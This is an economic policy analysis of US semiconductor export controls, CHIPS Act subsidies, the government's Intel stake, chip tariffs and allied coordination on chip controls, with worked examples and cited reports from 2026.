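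American workers may have lost more than the companies did. In 2016 the three firms' equipment sales to China were worth about 1.1 times all such equipment shipped there from the United States. By 2024 the ratio was 3.1, which means the share of these sales supplied by American factories fell from about nine-tenths to about a third. Some early controls covered only goods shipped from the United States, so companies could avoid them by manufacturing abroad. KLA's chief executive said in 2020 that a new rule would affect tools made in California, while the company also had factories in Israel and Singapore. ITIF's model would not account for any jobs lost this way, because it assumes that jobs rise and fall with revenue.

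The larger long-term danger to these companies is Chinese competition. Chinese toolmakers supplied between 10 and 15 percent of their home market in 2023, mostly with equipment for older chips. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that the controls are helping them gain market share. CSIS's *Designing Out U.S. Technology* accepts that the controls held China back at first but suggests that the costs to American industry could outweigh the benefits within a few years. Whitney, Schleich and Reinsch's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* adds that Chinese companies could use advanced packaging to work around their lack of the best machines. Applied Materials, which helped pay for that report, has an interest in looser controls but also has good information about its Chinese rivals.

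Allen's figures show that R&D spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew very fast from 2015 and somewhat more slowly after 2021, with no sudden boom after the controls. One explanation is that the controls of 2018 to 2020 made Chinese companies want domestic tools, while those of 2022 and 2023 also cut toolmakers off from foreign parts and expertise. Another is that Chinese factories had stockpiled foreign machines and needed fewer domestic ones for a while. Allen says the data cannot show which explanation is right. The data also leave out Huawei's equipment subsidiaries, which publish no accounts.

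He nevertheless concludes that Washington cannot turn back. Chinese customers now ask foreign equipment companies to keep American citizens out of their supply chains and to ship from outside the United States. In his view, half-hearted controls have nearly all the drawbacks of strict ones and few of the benefits. His claim that Washington cannot turn back is persuasive, since lifting the controls would not restore Chinese buyers' trust. But American policy can still affect how hard Chinese companies try to replace foreign machines, since YMTC's project began after Washington had cut off another Chinese company, the telecoms firm ZTE.

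Beijing is pressing chipmakers to buy Chinese equipment, so American suppliers will lose orders whatever Washington does. Chinese factories will also have to replace the foreign machines they stockpiled as these wear out. If Chinese toolmakers win the replacement orders, American equipment makers will suffer the losses they predicted in 2022, but only after several very profitable years.

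## Whether subsidies and tariffs build a chip industry

The United States uses export controls to hold back China's chip industry, and subsidies and tariffs to build up its own. The American share of the world's chipmaking capacity fell from about 37 percent in 1990 to about 10 percent in 2022, largely because factories cost less to build and run in East Asia. Government support for American plants can be worth its cost if experience lowers their production costs far enough, and soon enough, to repay it. Even if that never happens, a secure supply may be worth the extra cost.

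### How fast factories learn

A chip factory's costs fall with experience, mainly because its engineers find the causes of defects and more of the chips on each wafer work. Economists describe this with a learning curve:

c = c₁ × Q^(−b)

where c is the cost of a chip, Q is the number made so far, c₁ is the cost of the first one and b measures the speed of learning. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, estimated such curves from quarterly data on the makers of seven generations of DRAM, the ordinary memory in computers, between 1974 and 1992. Each doubling of total output cut costs by an average of 20 percent, which makes b about 0.32.

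Suppose a new American plant's wafers cost 30 percent more than a foreign rival's. If the rival stands still, the plant catches up after

ln 1.3 / ln(1 / 0.8) ≈ 1.2 doublings

A plant that had already made 100,000 wafers would need to make about 126,000 more to match its rival's cost per wafer. If the rival's wafers cost $10,000 each, a government would have to cover a gap of $3,000 on the first additional wafer and almost nothing on the last, or about $155 million in all. After that, the plant's wafers would cost less than the rival's.

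If the rival also learns and both plants double their total output in the same time, the gap stays at 30 percent. The next table assumes that both plants are on the same learning curve and that the rival is cheaper only because it has already made 226,000 wafers.

| Rival's output from now on | New plant's extra cost at 200,000 wafers | At 1 million wafers | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 38% cheaper | Ever cheaper |
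| Same as the new plant's | 17% | 4% | None |
| Five times the new plant's | 51% | 65% | 68% |

A subsidised plant therefore has to produce in volume, and a small one can fall further behind while its workers gain experience. Experience does not shrink differences in wages or building costs, so a plant's costs can stay above a rival's even after it has matched the rival's expertise.

Companies also learn from each other, though Irwin and Klenow found that a company learned three times as much from a chip it made itself as from one made by another company. In a simple case with two companies, a newcomer that had made no chips would still have a third of the leader's useful experience, so its costs would be at most about 42 percent higher than the leader's (3^0.32 ≈ 1.42). Irwin and Klenow also found that learning spread as much between countries as within them, so foreign competitors gain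 as much from an American plant's experience as American competitors do.

Supporters of laissez-faire can argue that a company expecting to become the cheapest producer could borrow against its future profits instead of relying on a subsidy. Learning from production justifies public money mainly when other companies benefit from it without paying, or when lenders are too impatient. Because foreign companies get much of that benefit, Irwin and Klenow's results support a joint programme among allies better than a purely national one.

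Other research suggests that learning is less powerful. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle* found smaller effects in DRAM after accounting for companies that made several products at once. If costs fell by only 10 percent with each doubling of cumulative output, a plant would need 2.5 doublings to close a 30 percent cost gap, which would bring its cumulative output to 5.6 times the current level. Irwin and Klenow also found that little learning carried over from one generation of memory to the next, so a plant may have to catch up again with each generation. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* found that learning comes from deliberate work on yields, and that some of it is lost when a company moves a process to another plant. TSMC faces that problem in Arizona, where it uses processes it developed in Taiwan.

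### Grants, credits and cancelled research

The CHIPS Act of August 2022 set aside $39 billion for factories and $11 billion for research. *Semiconductors* (2026), by Congress's audit agency, GAO, reports that by mid-July 2026 the Commerce Department had awarded about $31.7 billion in direct funding to 24 companies for 49 projects. By April, the department had paid out $13.1 billion. Intel received $7.9 billion of that under special terms, while the other companies had received only about 22 percent of what Commerce promised them.

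Payment is slow partly by design, since Commerce normally pays only after a company reaches a milestone such as finishing a building or installing equipment. Companies other than Intel had completed 24 milestones, about half by the expected date and all by the final deadline. Another 125 were in progress, nine of them late.

For most large projects, the act's tax credit is worth more than its grants. The credit originally covered 25 percent of a company's investment in a chip plant or a factory for chipmaking equipment, and Congress raised it to 35 percent in 2025. A company that spends $10 billion on an eligible plant therefore gets $3.5 billion back. By comparison, TSMC's grants of $6.6 billion equal 2.5 percent of the $265 billion it plans to invest in Arizona. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026), the credit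 covers only plants on which construction begins before 31 December 2026. TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona plant on 4 December.

The $11 billion research programme has gone badly. Commerce cancelled awards worth $7.8 billion, most of them to Natcast, a nonprofit that ran the new national chip research centre. Commerce said the previous administration had set up Natcast illegally. By July 2026 Commerce had spent only about 5 percent of the programme's money, and GAO found that the programme had lost at least two years of planning because of the change of course. Commerce now gives some of the money to companies in return for shares, including $150 million to xLight, which is developing a light source for EUV machines. Free traders have long warned that politicians will redirect industrial policy to suit themselves. This case supports that warning, though it does not show that public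 research on chips is a bad investment.

### The factories by late 2026

| Plant | Original start of production | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona, first plant | 2024 | In volume production since late 2024 |
| TSMC, Arizona, second plant | 2026 | Building complete, production due in the second half of 2027 |
| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | 2024 | Missed its 2024 target and a revised one of 2025 |
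| Intel, New Albany, Ohio | 2026 | Under construction, opening put back to 2030 |
| Micron, Clay, New York | 2028 | Construction began in January 2026, opening due in late 2030 |

Intel has done better in Arizona, where it began making chips with its newest process, 18A, in 2025. Micron expected to open a new plant in Idaho well before the one in New York.

The companies gave several reasons for the delays. TSMC could not find enough workers able to install chipmaking equipment, and building unions objected when it tried to bring them from Taiwan. Micron's New York site includes more than 200 acres of wetlands, which required an environmental review. TSMC and Samsung waited for grants that arrived later than they had expected. Intel lacked customers for its Ohio plant and said in 2025 that it might cancel the project if it could not find more. By contrast, TSMC brought its second Arizona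 plant forward from 2028 to 2027 because of demand for AI chips. Demand seems to have affected these schedules at least as much as subsidies did.

TSMC's first Arizona plant is the clearest success. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that the plant is making more than 100 million chips for Apple this year. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that early yields were about four percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan. In the second quarter of 2026, the plant made a profit of just under NT$19 billion on revenue of more than NT$40 billion (about $1.3 billion), according to *台積電亞利桑那廠營運規模擴大 第二季營收突破400億元* (何, 2026).

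A profit of almost half of revenue suggests that the plant's extra costs are manageable. But subsidies lower those costs and customers may pay more for American chips, so the profit does not show that Arizona is as cheap as Taiwan. In 2025 AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said chips from Arizona cost between 5 and 20 percent more. The research firm TechInsights estimated the difference in wafer costs at less than 10 percent, because chipmaking machines make up most of the cost and sell for about the same price everywhere.

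TSMC's Arizona plant has so far done less to secure the supply of chips. TSMC still does most of its advanced packaging in Taiwan, so some AI chips made in Arizona have to be shipped there before anyone can use them. In a blockade of Taiwan, American companies could have finished logic dies but no working AI chips. TSMC started early work on its first Arizona packaging plant only in 2026.

As a jobs programme, the CHIPS Act looks expensive. The Semiconductor Industry Association's projections imply about 115,000 new American chip jobs between 2023 and 2030, and it expected companies to have trouble filling 67,000 of them. Even if the Act's direct funding created all 115,000 jobs, it would come to about $275,000 per job, not counting the tax credit.

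### What companies would have built anyway

A subsidy doesn't add a plant if the company would have built it anyway. Suppose the government gives a 35 percent credit for plants that cost $10 billion each. If companies would have built a fifth of them without the credit, each additional plant costs taxpayers about $4.4 billion ($3.5 billion / 0.8). If they would have built four-fifths, each additional plant costs taxpayers $17.5 billion ($3.5 billion / 0.2), which is more than the $10 billion the government would have spent to build the plant itself.

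The timing of investments gives mixed evidence on whether the CHIPS Act caused them. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in 2020 and Samsung its Texas plant in 2021, before the act became law in August 2022. But both companies hoped for federal help, and local media reported that GlobalFoundries was waiting for the act before it submitted plans for a new plant in New York. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) that found chip companies began hiring in expectation of subsidies in June 2021, when the Senate passed an earlier bill. A comparison that starts in August 2022 would miss that earlier hiring.

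Commerce did not always consider whether a company needed a subsidy. Its selection criteria for awards to materials and equipment makers include how much a project depends on the subsidy. GAO's list of criteria for chip factories omits this, although officials did analyse companies' expected profits when setting the size of each award.

TSMC's later expansion is even harder to credit to the grants. The company raised its planned investment from $65 billion to $165 billion in March 2025 and to $265 billion in July 2026, without a matching increase in its grants. President Trump, who told Congress in 2025 to "get rid of" the CHIPS Act, thinks tariffs are the better incentive. The larger tax credit and the demand for AI chips also gave TSMC reasons to build, and nobody has separated these effects.

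The subsidies probably did more to change where and when companies built than how much they built. Free traders are probably right that AI demand would have led TSMC to build many new factories even without American subsidies, but they have a harder time explaining why it would have built them in Arizona, after the American share of capacity had fallen for three decades. That makes the subsidies a poor way to increase the world's supply of chips but a reasonable way to get factories built outside Taiwan.

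### The government as Intel's largest shareholder

Intel won the largest grant for factories, $7.9 billion, and another $3.2 billion to make secure chips for the military. It had received about $2.2 billion when the Trump administration put the rest on hold in March 2025. In August, Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over ties to China. Intel then agreed to give the government 433.3 million shares, about 10 percent of the company, in return for the remaining $8.9 billion.

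Court papers from a shareholder's lawsuit suggest that Intel had little choice about giving the government a 10% stake. According to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026), a Commerce Department lawyer told the company that a refusal "will have consequences" and mentioned that a friend in the administration would be valuable when Intel dealt with customers. Intel's board found the terms unattractive but approved them. Intel's lawyers reply that the board negotiated and got the grants released sooner. The Justice Department argues that the CHIPS Act allows such deals.

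The government's stake in Intel has been a good but volatile investment. The government paid $20.47 a share, or $8.9 billion in total. Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*, calculates that the shares were worth about $61 billion at their peak in June 2026 and $24 billion in early November. By the end of November they were worth about $25 billion, a paper gain of $16 billion. Taxpayers are clearly better off than if Commerce had given Intel the same money as a grant.

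The deal looks worse as a way to get factories built. Commerce removed Intel's remaining milestones and declared all six of its projects complete, because the company had already spent as much as the award. Intel no longer has to report progress on the original milestones, so Commerce gave up much of its leverage over the Ohio plant. The deal does offer some protection against a break-up, by giving Intel a strong reason to keep control of its factories. If Intel gives up majority ownership of its manufacturing business, the government can buy another 5 percent of the company at $20 a share, which would cost the other shareholders roughly $8 billion at late November prices.

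Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute called the government's stake in Intel a costly mistake in 2025. He renewed the criticism a year later in *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected* (Lincicome 2026), when the shares were still far above the price the government paid. He objects that one stake has grown into a broad and risky portfolio. Commerce has since taken shares in companies that mine rare earths, make magnets and refine metals. The rise in Intel's share price does not refute this objection. The AI boom lifted many chip stocks, and Arm and Marvell, which also set records in June, later fell about as far as Intel.

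Libertarians also worry, with good reason, about conflicts of interest. The government now profits when Intel wins customers, and it also decides which of those customers may export chips to China. In September 2025, a month after the government's deal, Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel while seeking permission to sell more chips in China. There is no public evidence that officials pressed Nvidia to invest, but a company in its position could reasonably think the investment would please them.

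### Who pays for a chip tariff

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president tax imports after the Commerce Department has investigated their effect on national security. Trump used it in January 2026 to impose a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced logic chips and computers that contain them. Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, explains that it covers only chips within set ranges of performance and memory bandwidth. It also exempts seven uses:

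- data centres in the United States
- research
- start-ups
- repairs
- the public sector
- consumer electronics
- civil industrial equipment

The exemption for data centres leaves most AI hardware untaxed. The United States imported $143.2 billion of computers almost free of the tariff in the first half of 2026, according to *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026). A 25 percent duty on all of them would have come to about $36 billion. The tariff has mattered most as a way to collect the government's share of Nvidia's H200 sales to China.

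This exemption may not last. Commerce was due to report on it by 1 July 2026 but had published nothing by late August. In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said a broad chip tariff was coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to American manufacturing (Law360, *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*). Such exemptions also give Washington something to offer allied chipmakers in return for investment. In late November the administration left chips out of separate tariffs it had proposed on countries it accuses of overproduction, because Section 232 already covers chips (안, 2026, *반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져*).

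Ending the exemption would raise the cost of a data centre by 15 percent (0.60 × 0.25) if imported servers make up 60 percent of that cost and the owner pays the whole 25 percent tariff. The same budget would then buy 13 percent less computing power. Owners could avoid the tariff by building abroad, which would further reduce computing power in the United States.

An industry group that represents large technology companies estimated that removing the exemption would cost $90 billion a year and 243,000 jobs. It expected companies to cancel, delay or move abroad about $450 billion of planned capacity. Its members buy many of these servers, so it benefits from a high estimate. At the pace of imports in early 2026, the duty itself would total about $72 billion a year. AI companies would bear that cost, but the money would go to the Treasury, so it would not be a loss to the country as a whole.

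An example with invented prices shows how a tariff or a subsidy can help a chipmaker. Suppose American buyers want a million chips a year. A chip costs $100 from Taiwan and $110 from Arizona, where factories can make only 100,000 a year. A 25 percent tariff raises the price of a Taiwanese chip to $125, and the Arizona factories can charge the same. Buyers pay $25 million more, of which $22.5 million goes to the Treasury and $2.5 million to the Arizona factories. A subsidy of $10 per American chip would have covered the factories' extra costs and supported the same production for $1 million.

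A tariff thus works best when domestic factories can already supply most of the market, or could soon, and their costs are only slightly higher than foreign ones. It also has to last long enough to justify building a plant, which takes years. The United States does not yet meet the first condition for AI chips, so a broad tariff now would mostly tax the companies whose lead over China it is supposed to protect. A credible threat of a tariff costs buyers less and may have contributed to TSMC's expansion. But the threat becomes less credible if Washington keeps extending exemptions, and the uncertainty makes data centres harder to plan.

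A tariff on imported chipmaking machines, which the January proclamation leaves open, would be worse for American factories. If machines make up two-thirds of the cost of a wafer and half of them are imported, a 25 percent tariff would raise the cost of an American wafer by about 8 percent. That is roughly the entire cost difference TechInsights estimated between Arizona and Taiwan.

### Two American programmes from the 1980s

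The United States tried to save its chip industry before, in the 1980s, when Japanese companies were driving American ones out of the memory chip market. In a 1986 agreement, Japan promised to stop selling chips below cost and to help foreign companies win about 20 percent of its chip market. A year later, the United States put 100 percent tariffs on $300 million of Japanese electronics because it thought Japan had broken the agreement.

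The price rules came too late for most American DRAM makers, which had already left the business. Memory prices rose, and in 1988 American computer makers faced a shortage. Japanese chipmakers earned more on each chip, and South Korean companies, which the agreement did not bind, gained an opportunity to expand. Free traders reasonably cite this as a case of protecting one industry at the expense of a more important one. But Micron survived and now makes high-bandwidth memory. Foreign companies also reached the 20 percent share in Japan by the end of 1992, although better American products probably contributed.

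Fourteen American chipmakers set up SEMATECH, a consortium for research on manufacturing, in 1987. The federal government paid about half of its budget, or roughly $100 million a year. Irwin and Klenow (1996) compared members with American chip companies that had not joined, and found that SEMATECH led its members to cut their total research spending by about $300 million a year. The cut suggests that members had stopped duplicating one another's research.

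The result gives the laissez-faire side a good argument. If members saved more than the consortium cost, they could have paid for it themselves, as they did after federal funding ended in 1996. But rivals may find it hard to start a joint project even when all of them would benefit, and the government's money may have solved that problem. On this reading, the government was right to help start SEMATECH and to stop funding it later.

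American chipmakers regained the lead in world sales in the early 1990s, but neither programme fully explains the recovery. Intel's microprocessors were selling well, and South Korean memory makers were taking business from Japanese ones. Bown and Wang (2024) also describe the separation of chip design from manufacturing, which let American companies prosper as designers while production moved to foundries in Asia. The industry therefore recovered without securing the domestic manufacturing that the CHIPS Act now subsidises.

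### Evidence from other countries

Economists used to judge industrial policy by checking whether subsidised industries did better than others, and often found that they did not. In *The New Economics of Industrial Policy*, Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2023) explain that this comparison can mislead because governments often help industries that are already in trouble, so poor results may reflect the trouble rather than the help.

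Newer studies look for cases where protection or support did not depend on an industry's prospects. The Napoleonic Wars cut France off from British trade, which protected some French regions from British cotton yarn more than others. Mechanised spinning grew faster in the better-protected regions, and the advantage lasted after the wars. In South Korea, industries favoured in the government's heavy-industry drive of the 1970s grew faster than others and kept growing after the support ended. Juhász and colleagues conclude that recent research is more favourable to industrial policy than older work, though results depend heavily on circumstances.

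These cases show that temporary support can create a lasting industry. They are weaker evidence that the country gained more than it spent, which is the free trader's concern. France and South Korea were also adopting technology that already existed elsewhere, whereas American foundries have to catch up with TSMC while it keeps improving. Their situation is closer to the last row of the learning table than to the first.

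In *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024) combined the industry's history, a computer analysis of policy documents and an economic model. They found that government support, mostly subsidies, had played an important part in the industry's growth in many countries. Free traders therefore cannot attribute the success of Asian factories over American ones to the market alone. But the fact that many governments subsidized chips does not prove that each subsidy was worthwhile, since governments may have been paying to keep up with one another.

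They also found that China's support was not exceptional once they allowed for the size of its market, despite the scale of its Big Fund. This fairly answers the charge that Beijing subsidises chips far more than other governments do. It is less reassuring to foreign competitors, because chipmakers learn by making more chips, and a large country's subsidies can pay for a great many.

Early estimates by Goldberg and colleagues pointed to less learning by doing than economists commonly assume, but to significant spillovers between countries. They think these spillovers probably arise because chip designers and equipment suppliers carry knowledge between the foundries they work with in different countries. A subsidy in one country can then lower costs in others, which makes a worldwide subsidy race less wasteful than it looks. Companies can also choose not to share this knowledge, and export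 controls bar them from sharing some of it with China. An American subsidy is therefore likely to help factories in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan more than those in China.

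## Whether allies and trading partners go along

The United States can subsidise a factory in Arizona without other governments' agreement, but its export controls fail if foreign companies sell China the same products. Washington therefore needs partners that will block such sales by their own companies, police the goods passing through their ports and accept limits on whom their data centres serve.

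### One machine with three suppliers

Chipmakers use atomic layer deposition machines to coat wafers with films a few atoms thick. ASM in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States sell them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese factories want 100 of these machines a year and normally buy 40 from Dutch companies, 30 from Japanese, 25 from American and 5 from Chinese. Each country's companies can raise their sales by half if customers need more.

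| Governments that ban sales | Machines China gets | American sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 25 |
| United States | 100 | 0 |
| United States and Japan | 67 | 0 |
| United States and Netherlands | 52 | 0 |
| All three | 7 | 0 |

If the United States bans sales alone, American companies lose 25 sales and China faces only some delay. A joint ban cuts China's supply by 93 percent, but it also makes cheating profitable. If Japan dropped out while the other two kept the ban, its companies would sell 45 machines, 50 percent more than before the controls.

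A sales ban also leaves China with the machines it already has. If 15 percent of the remaining machines failed permanently each year without the supplier's servicing, a factory that started with 1,000 would have 614 after three years. A ban on servicing can therefore shrink China's existing capacity, not just slow its growth as a sales ban does.

### Alignment and cheating in the Cold War

From 1950 to 1994, Western governments coordinated their embargo on the Soviet bloc through CoCom, a committee in Paris that was not based on a treaty. Members agreed on lists of restricted goods, and any member could veto an exception. The United States could also cut off aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the bloc. Even so, in 1957 Britain abandoned CoCom's limits on trade with China that were tighter than those on the Soviet bloc, and other members soon did the same.

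The closest precedent for today's foreign direct product rule dates from 1982. President Reagan tried to stop a Soviet gas pipeline to western Europe by forbidding European companies to supply equipment made with American technology. Britain and France told their companies to deliver anyway, and Reagan lifted the ban after about five months.

Pressure worked better after a clear case of cheating. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union milling machines and controls that could make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba Machine had told Japanese officials that the machines were a simpler type. When the sale became public in 1987, Congress moved to shut both companies out of the American market for three years, and Japan stiffened its penalties. Japan needed that market, but its government also accepted that the sale had broken rules Japan had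 agreed to.

CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia and gives no member a veto over another's exports. Washington therefore has to negotiate chip controls with each government separately.

### Dutch and Japanese machine controls

The Netherlands and Japan agreed in early 2023 to add their own controls to the American rules of October 2022, though CSIS notes that these did not entirely match the American ones. Since July 2023 Japan has required licences for 23 types of chipmaking machine. Its rule doesn't name China, but China is not among the 42 friendly destinations it exempts. The Dutch government began licensing ASML's more advanced immersion machines in September 2023. A year later it added two older models that Washington had been controlling on its own.

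The largest remaining gap is servicing. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that both countries still let their companies service machines in Chinese factories, including models they can no longer sell there. Experts cited by CNAS (2026) think China would struggle to keep its lithography machines running without this help. China has also bought hundreds of older immersion machines and uses them to make advanced chips, according to FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of a hawkish Washington think tank.

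FDD Action favours the MATCH Act, which would give allies 150 days to match American controls. If they did not, BIS would have to claim jurisdiction over any of their machines that contain American technology, as nearly all do. The bill has support in both parties, including from Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, according to *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), from Ricketts's office.

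The cost would fall heavily on ASML. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. J.P. Morgan estimates that the controls could cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent, as reported in 葉's *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (2026). China now accounts for about 20 percent of ASML's sales, so the bank seems to expect ASML to lose roughly half of its Chinese business.

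European governments object to the method as well as the cost. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies should settle export controls through consultation, and the Dutch government called the bill an unacceptable overreach. A senior European official told reporters that the White House responds to such complaints by saying the bill is Congress's own initiative. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* calls the idea that Washington can align its allies' controls "politically ambitious and operationally ambiguous".

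Congress may soon test that premise. The negotiated text of the annual defence bill, published on 8 December, includes the MATCH Act, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Neither chamber had yet held its final vote. The law would be hard for ASML to defy because the company makes light sources for its machines in San Diego. But the Dutch government, which oversees customs officers in Rotterdam, could still decline to enforce the law.

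### South Korea and Taiwan

American export controls are difficult for South Korea because its memory makers have large factories in China. By most estimates, these factories make 30 to 40 percent of Samsung's flash memory and a similar share of SK hynix's DRAM. The 2022 American rules would have cut the factories off from new machines, so BIS gave the companies a one-year exemption and then, in October 2023, standing permission to import what they needed.

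BIS announced on 29 August 2025 that it would withdraw this permission at the end of the year. South Korea's president had visited the White House four days earlier. BIS expected the change to add about 1,000 licence applications a year and said it would not approve machines for expanding or upgrading the plants. In December it eased the change by giving both companies annual licences for 2026. TSMC also received one for its plant in Nanjing.

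Annual licences give Washington more control over which machines go to China, and a new chance to bargain every year. They are awkward for Samsung and SK hynix, because a memory plant takes years to pay for itself. Both companies have complied, but they had little choice, since their plants depend on American machines.

Taiwan has stronger reasons of its own to cooperate. In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers, so Taiwanese companies now need their own government's permission to supply them. Taiwan has resisted Washington more over where chips are made than over who can buy them. In October 2025 its chief trade negotiator rejected an American proposal that half of the chips for the US market be made in American factories.

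### Chips for the Gulf

Washington has mostly offered the Gulf states chips in return for cooperation. The Emirati AI company G42 sold its holdings in Chinese companies and began removing Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. G42 needed American chips, and American officials had made their concerns about its Chinese ties clear. This is one of the best examples of a partner giving up Chinese technology, and it happened because the United States offered access to chips and threatened to withhold it.

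The Trump administration has used the same approach on a larger scale. In November 2025 it authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. A year later it agreed to allow exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Of these, 200,000 may go to American companies' data centres and the rest to Qatar's national AI company. The terms cover physical security, remote access and checks on customers.

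At 2.5 H100-equivalents each, 300,000 chips would provide as much compute as 750,000 H100s. That is more than a quarter of the compute available to Chinese companies at the end of 2025, so even a modest leak would matter. BIS can monitor an American operator's data centres fairly easily, because the operator has a great deal to lose in the United States. For the third of the chips outside those data centres, BIS will depend more on Qatari cooperation.

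### Malaysia and Singapore after the November rule

Southeast Asian governments have faced more pressure and received fewer rewards. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, adds a licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, and threatens to downgrade the export status of countries that tolerate evasion.

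Malaysia had already begun to cooperate. In July 2025, it began requiring permits to re-export American AI chips, days after reports that Washington was drafting chip restrictions on Malaysia and Thailand. In November 2026, Malaysia told data centres to obey the new rule and promised to notify 117 approved projects once Washington explained the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

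Governments asked to help enforce export controls may lack the information to do so. *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (The News International, 2026) reports that the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, had to ask Washington for the importers' names because Malaysia lacked proper records of who buys the chips. BIS wants Malaysian officials to catch diversion but had apparently not given them this basic information.

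In parliament on 1 December, Malaysian Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted an American condition that chips American companies make in Malaysia go only to the United States, saying "we have no other choice" if the industry was to advance. But he refused to stop Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

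Singapore's government reacted cautiously, saying it did not condone companies using the country to get round other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, 2026). It had shown some willingness to act in February 2025, when prosecutors charged three men with fraud over servers thought to contain Nvidia chips. Two weeks after the November rule, the US official Jacob Helberg praised Singapore's cooperation on export controls (AsiaOne, *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres*, 2026). The licence requirement stayed in place, so cooperating has not yet brought Singapore better terms.

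### Tariff relief for investment

In April 2025 Trump announced tariffs on nearly every trading partner, then lowered them for governments that promised to invest in the United States.

| Partner | Tariff announced in April 2025 | Tariff under the deal | Promised investment in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 24% | 15% | $550 billion |
| European Union | 20% | 15% | $600 billion |
| South Korea | 25% | 15% | $350 billion |
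| Taiwan | 32% | 15% | $250 billion, plus $250 billion of credit guarantees |

These totals include different kinds of money. Japan promised state-backed loans, guarantees and equity for projects that Trump selects, while the EU forecast what its private companies would invest. South Korea negotiated a limit of $20 billion a year on the cash portion of its $350 billion because the full amount was more than four-fifths of its foreign reserves.

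Some trade deals also cover AI directly. The EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and to adopt security standards to prevent technology leaks. Taiwan's agreement of January 2026 lets chipmakers that are building American factories import chips free of Section 232 tariffs, up to 2.5 times the planned capacity, during construction. In an October 2025 agreement, Malaysia promised to align with American export controls and to keep its companies from supplying what those controls stop American companies from selling.

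In principle, then, the United States can use tariffs to get partners to cooperate on export controls. But Washington mostly asked for investment and market access, and each concession a partner makes on those leaves it with less to offer on machines and chips.

### Pax Silica

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to coordinate supply chains for AI, from minerals to data centres. Early signatories included Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom. The EU, the Netherlands, Germany and Greece joined in June 2026, according to Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026). By then Pax Silica had more than 20 supporters. In July, Wang's *Italy, US to sign Pax Silica pact on AI, chip supply chains* (2026) reported that Italy was about to sign a related agreement.

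The Pax Silica declaration does not bind members to any export control, and the funding is small. IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) lists $50 million of American foreign assistance, a training programme with Stanford University, and Pax Pass, a system for moving high-value AI goods between members. A later declaration, signed in San Francisco by the United States and nine partners, came with a proposed fund of $250 million, less than the price of one of ASML's newest EUV machines. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) raises doubts about how governments will finance and monitor these commitments.

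Joining Pax Silica has also given members little protection from US pressure. Singapore signed at the start, but BIS still named it as a country with a high risk of diversion. The Netherlands joined while Congress was working on the MATCH Act. Pax Silica may yet become a forum for agreeing on joint controls, as CoCom was, but so far it has mainly produced declarations.

### The American AI Exports Program

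The American AI Exports Program, which Trump ordered in July 2025, is meant to give other countries an attractive alternative to Chinese technology. Groups of companies offer complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security and applications. The Commerce Department received 78 applications by the deadline (International Trade Administration, *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps*, 2026) and chose the first 33 packages on 16 November 2026. The chosen groups get faster export licensing, priority referrals for federal financing and help from American diplomats (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026).

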